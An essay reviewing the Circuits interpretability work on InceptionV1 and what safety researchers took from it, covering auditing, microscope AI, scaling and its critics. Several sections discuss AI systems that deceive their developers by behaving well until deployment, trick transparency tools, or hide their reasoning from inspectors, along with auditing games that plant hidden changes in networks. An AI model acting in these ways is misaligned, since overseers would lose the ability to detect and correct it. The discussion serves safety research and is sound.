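Automatic methods also make it possible to test more neurons. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that applying their human test to all of InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000, and they released their data to help others develop cheaper measures. According to Colin and colleagues, Zimmermann and others later replaced the human judge with a measure of how similar images look. Its scores correlated with people's, and the differences between networks came mostly from a minority of neurons that were very hard to interpret. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large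 AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes computed measures of how clear a neuron's examples are and whether they show several distinct things, and compares these measures with human perception in user studies.

Such scores indicate whether a neuron looks interpretable, not whether a particular description of it is correct. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) has a program propose a description of a neuron and then check it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) keeps human judges but chooses more carefully which images they label, which reduced the cost of labelling about 30-fold.

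Colin and colleagues also replaced the choice between two photographs with a task that is harder to solve by elimination. They used features that sparse autoencoders found in six vision transformers. Participants saw a MACO visualization, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in each, then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labels and 71 to 80 for four newer general-purpose networks of similar size. Participants received all three aids together, so the scores don't show how much the visualizations contributed.

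In a second task, participants described features in their own words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, although that network had the lowest score in the clicking task and people's descriptions of its features agreed the least.

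## What safety researchers drew from the work in 2020 and 2021

The altered networks that Geirhos and colleagues built would mislead an auditor who relied on feature visualizations. Several AI safety researchers hoped to use interpretability for that kind of audit. They worried that a future system might pursue aims its developers never intended and still behave well in every test. If people could understand the network's internal workings, they might find the problem before releasing the system.

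Getting from the findings on InceptionV1 to this hope takes three premises:

1. People can reverse engineer a trained network into something they understand.
2. They will still be able to do so when networks are much larger and more capable.
3. What they find will reveal dangerous reasoning before anyone deploys the system.

The Circuits thread supports the premise that neural networks can be reverse engineered, at least for parts of one network. It offers little evidence about whether this would work at larger scale. It also can't test whether auditors would spot dangerous reasoning, because an image classifier doesn't make plans that it could conceal.

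### Four ways interpretability might help

Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) laid out much of the argument four months before the thread began. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Hubinger, a safety researcher, wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah, who led Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team. Hubinger stressed that the post was his own interpretation. In the comments, Olah called it a "pretty accurate description" of his views but credited many of the ideas to a wider group of researchers around Distill.

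Olah considered auditing the most important use. Before deployment, developers would examine a system with every tool they had, and if it had learned the wrong thing, they would discard it and train another. His team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher changed a network, for instance to make it label images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the images the network got wrong.

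The game is easier than the real task because auditors can start from a labelled output. An auditor of InceptionV1 could follow unusually strong weights from the rifle class back to dog and cat neurons. An unintended aim in an advanced system would have no such label. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year later, wanted to know how successful the auditors had been.

Olah also hoped that developers would start to design networks deliberately, instead of trying many changes and keeping whatever raised a score. Hubinger relayed Olah's comparison with bridges, in which people who have only seen wood piled up may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge. Once they have watched engineers analyse one, they will notice when nobody has done the analysis.

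The same understanding could help people build more powerful systems sooner. Olah accepted this risk, partly because he had seen little sign of it. He wrote below the post that his team had found InceptionV1's detectors for three-dimensional curvature all forming in one place, so adding neurons there might improve how the network handled shape. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers and tried a dozen other changes more or less at random, with much better results.

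People could also use interpretability during training to reward a network for how it reaches an answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Training might then produce a network that appears sound when people inspect it with interpretability tools but isn't. Olah and his co-authors had warned of this in an earlier article.

### Microscopes instead of agents

The most unusual of the four uses was microscope AI, a term Cammarata coined. Most safety researchers assumed that advanced AI would consist of agents, systems that take actions to achieve goals. A microscope AI would take no actions. Developers would train a network only to predict data, then study its insides to find out what it had learned about the world. Hubinger gave the example of Google Translate, which gives its users translations. A microscope version would instead give them the knowledge of language implicit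 in the network.

Olah remarked in the discussion that, through work on InceptionV1, he had learned more than he ever needed to know about the features that distinguish types of dog.

Filan suggested the board game Go as a harder test. Programs had played it better than people for several years, and players had learned a lot by studying their moves. But he didn't know of anything new about Go that anyone had learned by looking inside the networks. As far as he knew, nobody could even say whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, though this would have been unusually easy to check. He couldn't tell whether the approach had failed or too few people had tried it.

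Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents, but Hubinger (2020) was somewhat more hopeful in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. If people mainly want advanced AI for a few important decisions, such as those in running a company or doing AI research, better-informed humans might be enough. Microscopes would be of little use for tasks that need fine motor control or huge numbers of small decisions.

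Hubinger also identified a safety problem. The plan requires transparency tools to confirm that the network only makes predictions and doesn't optimise, meaning that it doesn't search for whatever best serves some goal. But a good model of the world should be able to predict what a skilled agent would do. If that agent wants to maximise U in situation x, the answer is

`a* = argmax_a E[ U | x, a ]`

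where a runs over the possible actions and E is the expected value. To find a*, the network probably has to carry out some kind of search, even though the goal belongs to someone else. Hubinger considered it an open question whether anyone could draw a sensible line between modelling and optimising. The thread doesn't help here. None of its circuits searches over possible actions, so it gave no indication of what an auditor should look for.

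### How much of a network people would have to read

Olah compared the goal of his research to running a compiler in reverse, turning a network's weights back into code that people can understand. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but he thought it could be faithful to the network. He suspected that networks learn meaningful features, so people willing to inspect every neuron could understand them all.

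Wei Dai, commenting on Hubinger's post, asked whether "faithful" meant that the code had to give the same output as the network for every input or only had to capture the important parts. Gabriel Goh, a member of Clarity, replied that exact agreement was nearly impossible. His working definition was an interpretable network that could replace the original without any loss of final accuracy. Researchers could round weights, or remove those that made no difference to accuracy, but they were not seeking an approximation.

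No result in the thread met this standard. The hand-written curve circuit came closest, but it lacked the original's robustness to colours and textures.

Safety researchers who discussed *Zoom In* after its publication debated how useful a partial understanding would be. One worry was that people might explain 95 per cent of a network's weights and miss something dangerous in the rest. In InceptionV1, the other 5 per cent would be about 340,000 weights, nearly seven times as many as in the hand-written network. One suggestion was to rebuild a network from only the parts people understood and measure how much worse it performed. A large drop would mean that the explanation left out a lot, but a small drop would be less informative, because behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances hardly affects average accuracy.

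A more optimistic reply was that ordinary training is unlikely to hide something as substantial as deception by accident, so deception would stay hidden only if the network were already working against its inspectors. But Ilyas and colleagues had shown in their research on adversarial examples that ordinary training produces useful patterns that people can't see. It was unclear whether anything as complex as planning could go unnoticed in the same way.

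Another objection came from residual networks, which can have a hundred or more layers. Each block adds a correction F to what it receives:

`x_L = x_0 + F_1(x_0) + F_2(x_1) + … + F_L(x_{L−1})`

When a residual network is deep, each correction can be small. The network then seems to refine the data gradually, which looks very different from a series of readable steps, such as combining windows and wheels to recognize a car. The Circuits thread partly answered this objection by reporting high-low frequency detectors and their circuit in a 50-layer residual network. But those detectors were in early layers, and the objection applies most strongly to later layers, after many more corrections.

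A third comparison was with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Anyone can work out what a single cell will do next, but there is generally no shortcut for predicting the grid a million steps ahead. Similarly, people might understand every circuit in a network and still be unable to predict what the network will do. Others were more hopeful. They answered that a trained network, unlike an arbitrary computation, learns from a world where things like trees and cars recur in similar forms, so it should reflect some of that regularity.

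John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, developed a general version of this idea, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. He proposed that a small amount of information about most things is enough to predict what matters at a distance (a person can say a lot about a tree without knowing the state of each cell), and that many different kinds of learning system will settle on the same summaries. If so, an advanced AI's concepts should be largely recognisable to people. Universality would be expected if Wentworth is right, but the thread found it mostly for simple visual features in networks trained on similar photographs, while the hypothesis requires it to hold for abstract concepts in very different systems.

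### From thousands of neurons to billions of parameters

Hubinger described how Olah expected the difficulty of interpretation to rise and fall as models improve. The simplest models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are messy because, Olah thought, they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused versions. He expected more powerful networks to become clearer until they reach roughly human level, and beyond that to form concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien.

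His example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet. This is weak support for a trend that has to continue up to human-level AI, and in the later Tübingen experiments, no newer vision network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

Rohin Shah had reached a similar view before he knew of Olah's. In an August 2019 interview, published by AI Impacts as *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he predicted that AI systems would probably become more interpretable as they became more powerful, because they would use features that people also use. He thought this would probably still be true of a system ten times as intelligent as a person.

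The thread persuaded some safety researchers that reverse engineering a neural network was possible but left them unsure whether it would scale. Nicholas, a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, wrote in August 2020 that the first three articles had largely convinced him that most of a network could be understood this way. He saw scaling as the main open question and wanted a measure of interpretability that researchers could apply to each year's best vision models, which would have tested Olah's curve directly.

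Shah reviewed the later articles in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021. He found the progress "pretty incredible" and thought the reconstruction of 50,000 parameters was good validation of the method. The authors' thoroughness also impressed him, since their first three kinds of evidence often convinced him and they would then present three more. But he pointed out that large language models have billions of parameters. A model with one billion has 20,000 times as many as the curve circuit.

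That number may understate the gap. Symmetry had made the curve circuit much quicker to describe, and Shah wondered what the equivalent would be in language, or whether such symmetry is specific to vision. If language has no equivalent, a circuit of the same size would take far more effort to describe.

Filan was more sceptical. In his review of Hubinger's post, he wrote that Olah's team had now said something about the insides of AI systems, but only by manually inspecting the weights and neurons, a method he did not expect to scale. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about 1,700 hours, a little less than a working year, to look at InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons. A network with a thousand times as many neurons would take more than 800 working years.

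Filan also thought Olah's argument had a gap. Even if a network's concepts are easy to understand, people may be unable to find them. People understand human concepts easily, yet neuroscientists can't recover them in detail from the brain's wiring and chemistry. Filan found the research promising, but he thought readers who were convinced by it were relying mostly on their trust in the researchers.

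Olah called it a reasonable concern that his results might not carry over to other models, and he said that the work might stall. He listed the differences that people usually raised, including language, planning, very large size and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. But he recalled that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models, and he warned against raising the standard for success whenever researchers made progress. He also said he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism".

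By 2021 Olah had moved to Anthropic and no longer relied on vision models alone to make his case. In an 80,000 Hours interview that year, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he discussed whether findings about vision extend to language and why he thought it necessary to work with the largest models.

*Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a post from November 2021, expressed much more optimism than its author had felt four years earlier, and gave Olah a lot of the credit. The author was not worried about scale and thought the most exciting work was to understand a tiny part of a network in extreme detail, as *Curve Detectors* did. This approach makes sense if the aim is to develop reliable methods, but people or programs would still need to apply those methods more widely.

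### Catching a system that hides its aims

Even a complete and readable description would help only if an auditor could recognise what was wrong. Hubinger emphasised this problem in his 2020 comparison of safety proposals. He used "inner alignment" to mean whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on. At least six of the eleven proposals he compared depended on transparency tools to check this or something closely related. Most of the others built an overseer's judgement of the system into its training.

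In the simplest of these proposals, people train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, then use tools to inspect it. Hubinger thought inspection could plausibly catch an agent that had learned a substitute for the intended goal, such as a cleaning robot that tries to keep dirt out of its camera's view. He thought it was unlikely to catch deception, where a system with other goals behaves well so that its developers will deploy it. Such a system might try to trick the tools, and designing tools that withstand this could be very hard.

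Hubinger saw two ways around the problem. Developers could make the checks part of training, to prevent deception from developing, or look for a simpler property that rules it out, such as myopia. A myopic system chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what a person would say, and ignores the consequences. Verifying this might be easier than searching for every possible form of deception. But he warned that even an overseer more capable than the system might fail, because hiding something could be easier than finding it.

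Ben Pace compared the problem to computer security in his comments on the 2019 post. A large program written without security in mind is very hard to secure afterwards, even though engineers can read every line. By that analogy, a network translated into code the size of the Linux kernel could still contain dangers that nobody noticed.

*Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* is more hopeful on this point too. It grants that models might eventually hide their reasoning, but suggests that this could be extremely hard and that careful observers would probably see it happening. Even if the most advanced systems succeeded, researchers would have learned a great deal from less capable ones.

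Olah wrote *Interpretability*, a section of a 2021 request for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He asked for progress towards reverse engineering networks into algorithms that people can understand, mainly so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated. He divided potential failures into known and unknown ones. Developers can often write tests for known failures, so the case for reverse engineering a network is strongest for the unknown ones.

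High-low frequency detectors are the thread's best evidence that this could work, because the researchers found and explained a feature they had not been looking for. But the feature was harmless, and nothing in training rewarded the network for hiding it. The game-playing network that Hilton and colleagues studied was at least an agent, but the features they identified corresponded to objects on the screen and gave little insight into how a network might represent a plan.

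### The same premises in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled these premises, which they now discuss mainly in relation to language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, set out what the field still had to solve. Olah said that year that interference weights were still an obstacle to general descriptions of circuits, which the reverse compiler he had imagined in 2019 would need. Smith and colleagues had disappointing results when they used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests. This bears on the premise about dangerous reasoning, because finding a hidden aim is a much harder task.

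## Objections about selective examples, scale and practical use

Safety researchers mostly asked what the Circuits thread implied for future systems. Other critics, some of whom shared the safety researchers' aims, objected to the existing work on InceptionV1. They suspected that the Circuits researchers had shown their best examples, that analyzing a whole network this way would take too long, and that engineers could do little with the results.

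### What it means to understand 3,000 neurons

In June 2020, Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons, including about 80 per cent of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons, the group understood about 845 neurons there and about 2,155 of the other 8,944, or 24 per cent. Coverage was therefore much lower in the layers that contain the dog and car detectors.

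Olah said the group had used a battery of techniques, but he gave no rule for when a neuron counted as understood. Nobody outside the group seems to have checked the number. Readers can at least check the early layers, because the survey of early vision sorted every neuron there into a family. The thread has no similar survey of the later layers.

"Understood" could mean that researchers had grasped a neuron's main function at a glance or that they had studied it in detail. Cammarata and colleagues wrote that a researcher can usually grasp the main function of a neuron family at a glance, and that they had understood the basics of curve detectors when they first saw them. They then spent months studying the ten neurons. If that took one person three months, studying 3,000 neurons at the same rate would have taken 75 years of work. A team of about five people had been working for roughly two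 years, so most of the 3,000 must have received something much closer to a glance.

A modest test could have shown how reliable the count was. Someone outside the group could have drawn 100 neurons at random, predicted their responses from the group's descriptions, and counted the successes. If the true share was 30 per cent, the result would usually have fallen within nine percentage points of it:

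`1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09`

### Choosing which circuits to show

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works, mostly on the insides of neural networks, in *Toward Transparent AI* and called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". Cherry-picking makes a method look better than it is and can lead a field to favour methods that explain only the simplest parts of a network. They wanted researchers who study circuits to also explain neurons chosen at random or by someone trying to make the method fail.

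Stephen Casper, one of the survey's authors, applied this criticism to the Circuits work in a series of posts in 2023. He compared the clear images on the cover of *Feature Visualization* with images he had picked, without looking for good ones, from a deep layer of a later network, Inception-v4. The Inception-v4 images were much harder to describe. He also objected that "Zoom In" presented a few circuits without correcting for the huge number that were available to choose from.

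Selective examples are a concern because a large network can contain convincing patterns by chance. The layers mixed3a and mixed3b have 256 × 480 = 122,880 pairs of neurons between them. If one grid of weights in 10,000 happened to look like a curve, a researcher who searched them all would find about twelve. But luck is a poor explanation for the curve circuit, because the same pattern appears for many pairs of neurons and rotates with their orientation. The dog-head circuit has only two mirrored pathways, so chance is harder to rule out there.

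Casper wrote that Cammarata and colleagues had made their case about curves thoroughly enough to leave little room for plausible doubt, but had shown their methods to be useful only for the very simple task of characterising curve detection.

Olah and colleagues warned in "Zoom In" that it might give "an overly rosy picture", and went on to describe polysemantic neurons. Other groups provided better evidence against the charge of selection by sampling neurons at random. In the Tübingen experiments, people predicted the responses of randomly chosen InceptionV1 neurons about as well as those of hand-picked ones, and Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network down to circuits for random neurons. But recognising the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron is easier than explaining how the network computes its response, and a pruned circuit can reproduce a response that nobody understands,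 so the objection still applies to circuits that people can explain.

### Claims that a test could prove wrong

"Zoom In" compared interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, where researchers don't agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. To judge such work, Olah and colleagues suggested treating a network as biologists treat an organism. Researchers would make factual claims about it and require them to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible test could prove them wrong.

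Claims about a whole network rarely meet this standard, because it is hard to say anything precise and true about something so complicated. Claims about a small circuit can meet it, because the circuit's behavior can be predicted mathematically. For example, a detector might receive evidence of 62 from the top of an arch and 16 from its sides, then subtract 20, for an output of 58. Someone who understands the detector can predict that deleting the weights for the top will stop it from firing, because 16 − 20 is negative.

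Seven months after "Zoom In" appeared, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that much of the field relied on intuition instead of testable hypotheses. They listed "Zoom In" among works that based their claims only on visualizations or qualitative properties. This criticism was fairer for the dog-head circuit, but too harsh for the curve detectors, since Cammarata and colleagues had published tuning curves and labelled data for them earlier that year.

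Leavitt and Morcos worried that a striking picture makes people feel they understand something whether or not the picture is accurate. They borrowed an example from Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, in which a neuron responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. A program searching for the neuron's ideal image might produce a plain grey square, the single most probable image under that kind of noise, but almost no real sample looks like that. In an image made of 150,528 numbers, a typical sample lies about √150,528 ≈ 388 standard deviations from plain grey.

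They also showed how to strengthen a hypothesis step by step, and used curves in their strongest example. The right-hand column below shows the closest match from the Circuits work.

| Strength | Example from Leavitt and Morcos | Closest match in the Circuits work |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks" |
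| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist | The ten curve detectors |
| Average | Removing selective neurons should lower accuracy | Animals facing right misclassified after the removal of one detector |
| Strong | Removing curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective they are | None |

A rival to the strong version is that the network relies more on curve features spread over several neurons than on single curve neurons. If so, removing the directions that represent those features should do more damage than removing single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos considered "foundation" too vague to test, and "fundamental unit" has the same problem. Gorton's autoencoders have since supplied candidate directions for curves, so researchers can now compare the two kinds of removal in InceptionV1, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

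However, this scale measures whether a feature matters for accuracy, and the thread was much better at explaining mechanisms than at showing how much they matter. Most of the work on curves concerned how the neurons compute their responses, and those claims could have been refuted. For instance, the hand-written network might not have responded to curves.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to more recent research and finds that causal and mechanistic studies come closer to it than older methods do, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that now includes work in the style of the Circuits thread. They argue that networks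 contain implicit explanations that people can extract. Their definition states what the field should produce, and each published circuit still has to meet it.

### How long a whole network would take

Cammarata and colleagues had expected studying the curve detectors to take a week, but it took "months". The table scales both figures to 10,000 neurons, assuming that "months" means three months of one person's time and that a working year has 48 weeks.

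| Assumption | Time for one person |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes per neuron | About 1 year |
| One week for every ten neurons | About 21 years |
| Three months for every ten neurons | 250 years |
| Three months for every two neurons | 1,250 years |

The estimate of 250 years already allows for symmetry, since it treats every ten neurons as one family. The last row is for mirrored pairs, which are more common in the middle layers. Counting weights gives a lower estimate. The hand-written curve network had about 50,000 parameters, and InceptionV1 has 136 times as many. At three months for each 50,000, the whole network would take 34 years. This estimate is lower partly because explaining the curve detectors also explains many neurons in earlier layers.

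A well-funded team could do 34 years of work, and perhaps 250, but InceptionV1 was already old and small in 2020. ConvNeXt-B, one of the networks in the Tübingen experiments, has 13 times as many parameters as InceptionV1. Räuker and colleagues cited *Curve Detectors* as an example of experts spending many hours to explain something very simple.

Cammarata and colleagues had answered that part of their effort went into techniques that would work on other neurons, such as using drawn images and editing circuits. Later families of neurons should therefore take less time to study. Symmetry also helps, but mostly in the early layers, where families of rotated copies are common.

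Olah and colleagues placed more hope in recurring motifs. Understanding one motif makes it easier to understand the circuits that contain it, and they thought that studying motifs might eventually matter more than studying individual circuits. So far this has clearly worked only for equivariance. But Olah noted in his talk that biologists find motifs by analysing networks in which most possible connections are missing, and he did not know of an equivalent method for artificial networks, where most connections are present.

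Automation has made the most progress. Programs can now recover the car circuit and cut a network down to the parts that one neuron needs, but they mostly identify which parts matter, and people still have to work out what those parts do. Räuker and colleagues thought people should check explanations rather than invent them. Casper argued that automating the search for explanations was the only mechanistic work safety researchers should prioritise.

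One reader replied that this standard was too strict, because it would be enough for human effort to grow much more slowly than the network. If effort grew with the logarithm of the number of neurons, a network with 10 million neurons would need only 1.75 times as much work as one with 10,000. No work on vision circuits has yet shown growth that slow.

### Whether a short explanation exists

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that advanced AI probably has no explanation that a person could follow, in which case more time would not help. They compared networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps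 a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. They reasoned that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller.

That would mean shrinking the model about a billion-fold, which the Circuits researchers never promised. Olah had imagined code as long as the Linux kernel. Symmetry shortened the description of the curve circuit by a factor of about 50, and the same saving across InceptionV1 would leave 136,000 numbers. People could look these up and check them, though nobody could remember them all.

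Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more convincingly that a summary keeps common patterns and drops rare cases, and that rare cases are often where an AI system becomes dangerous. The hand-written curve network, which lacked the original's robustness to colours and textures, is a mild example.

Casper made the related point that a task people can solve with a simple program doesn't need deep learning. Curve detection fits his objection poorly, since Cammarata and colleagues noted that finding curves in natural photographs is arguably an unsolved problem in classical computer vision. But the part Olah wrote by hand worked best on plain drawings, the easy case, so the reconstruction doesn't fully answer Casper.

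### The applications the thread tried

Räuker and colleagues considered interpretability research at the time "largely unproductive" because it gave engineers so few tools. In their view, the weakest way to evaluate an explanation is to look at a picture and say what it resembles. Making a prediction and testing it is better, and using the explanation to do something useful, such as finding a bug, is better still. They counted *Curve Detectors* as some progress towards practical use because it helped reverse engineer a system.

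Cammarata and colleagues did try to use the curve neurons. Besides the prototype that traced curves in photographs, they built one that described each curve as a spline, a smooth line set by a few control points, so that a program could adjust the whole line instead of separate pixels. They also looked for groups of neurons that respond to butterflies across many photographs. They combined these with splines in a procedure that finds the butterflies in an image and returns equations for curves that fit them. They suggested that a more developed version could help turn film of butterflies into an animation.

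They did not compare any of this with existing software in detail, and expected classical curve-tracing algorithms to do better. The prototypes show that a programmer can use a network's neurons as components without knowing how to write a butterfly detector, but not that engineers would choose this method.

Researchers in the thread edited weights mainly to test their understanding of the networks. Olah's group removed the right-facing head detector, and Hilton and colleagues blinded their game-playing network to buzzsaws. Each network became worse in the way the researchers expected, but neither edit corrected a mistake that the original network made.

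### Faults that researchers have found and fixed

Vision researchers have since found and corrected faults by looking inside networks, though often without tracing circuits. Räuker and colleagues list methods that describe neurons automatically and have revealed undesirable biases. They also describe Shapley values, which average the effect of removing a neuron over many combinations of other removed neurons. For example, suppose removing either of two neurons alone doesn't affect accuracy, but removing both lowers it by ten percentage points. Removing a neuron first has no effect and removing it second lowers accuracy by ten points, so each neuron gets a value of five. Researchers have used these values to choose which neurons to remove or change to reduce bias or make a network more robust.

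Another approach is to train the network to be readable. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays, which had to express its reasoning in concepts specified by medical experts. When experts corrected its concepts, its predictions improved significantly. This is useful in practice, but it required no reverse engineering, and the experts had to choose the concepts in advance.

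The clearest circuit-based repair is by Żukowska and colleagues, who made a version of CLIP less easily misled by written words. They also deactivated a circuit associated with violent content and changed how CLIP interpreted an image. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), a paper on finding small circuits in classifiers, edits by Rajaram and colleagues also made vision models more robust.

These results weaken the claim that vision circuits are useless. But Żukowska and colleagues' comparison with random circuits shows only that they found the right connections. An engineer would also want to know whether editing a circuit works better than a simpler remedy, such as training the network on more images with misleading labels. Casper insisted on this kind of comparison because he thought researchers tended to judge difficult, interesting methods more leniently than simple ones. Nobody seems to have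 used a circuit in InceptionV1 to find and fix a fault that other methods had missed.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests circuits in language models on sentences such as "After Ana and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the right answer is Ana. Most of the circuits preserved the model's correct answers but did not adequately reproduce its errors, which makes them poor tools for finding out why the model fails.

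The same problem probably affects some vision circuits. The circuits that Anani and colleagues extracted from ResNet-101 were 17 percentage points more accurate than the full network on images of their own class. So on at least 17 per cent of those images, the network made a mistake that the circuit did not. The cause of those mistakes was outside the circuit or depended on its interaction with the rest of the network.

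### Criticism that concerns language models

Much of the recent criticism has little to do with InceptionV1. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on interpretability "roughly nonexistent", but only one of their five examples, feature visualization, concerns the meaning of neurons in image classifiers. They object that neurons often respond to unrelated things and that visualizations look strange unless someone selects the good ones. Their other vision example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced an answer, but the thread's claims about circuits were not based on them.

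The remaining examples are about language models. One neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. A months-long analysis of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, explained less when the task format changed slightly. The last example is Smith and colleagues' disappointing result with sparse autoencoders.

The problem shown by the BERT example could also affect vision models, because dataset examples depend on the dataset they are drawn from. Tests with drawn curves provided an independent check on the curve detectors, but many other neurons had no such check.

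Lee and colleagues' evidence that features are unreliable also comes mostly from language models. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, work for some inputs but not for similar ones, or have the same effect as changing a different feature. In one case, an autoencoder trained on chats found a refusal feature that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Researchers mostly studied InceptionV1's features on ImageNet photographs, so those features could also mean something different on, say, medical scans.

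Defenders of interpretability disagree about how much it needs to achieve. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more work on it in 2025, hoping for something like a brain scan for AI within five to ten years. He thought it could also help scientists understand the patterns that AI finds in DNA and proteins. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer hoped to reverse engineer models completely and now saw the research as one useful tool among many. He had once expected a "low chance of incredibly big deal" and now expected a "high chance of medium big deal". The objection about scale is less serious for this more modest goal, because a partial explanation can still help someone find a fault.

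Others think it is too early to demand applications. Even *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which asks whether feature visualizations are useful or reliable at all, grants that most mechanistic work was not yet aimed at being useful. Olah and colleagues had made a similar defence in "Zoom In", using the history of the microscope. Scientists made little use of microscopes for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published his drawings, including the first picture of a cell, a qualitative discovery that changed biology.

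The comparison is a good reason to allow exploratory work, but many unproductive lines of research also looked promising at first. Nobody seems to have met the more demanding test that Olah set in 2020, which was to understand all of InceptionV1, even if it took immense effort.
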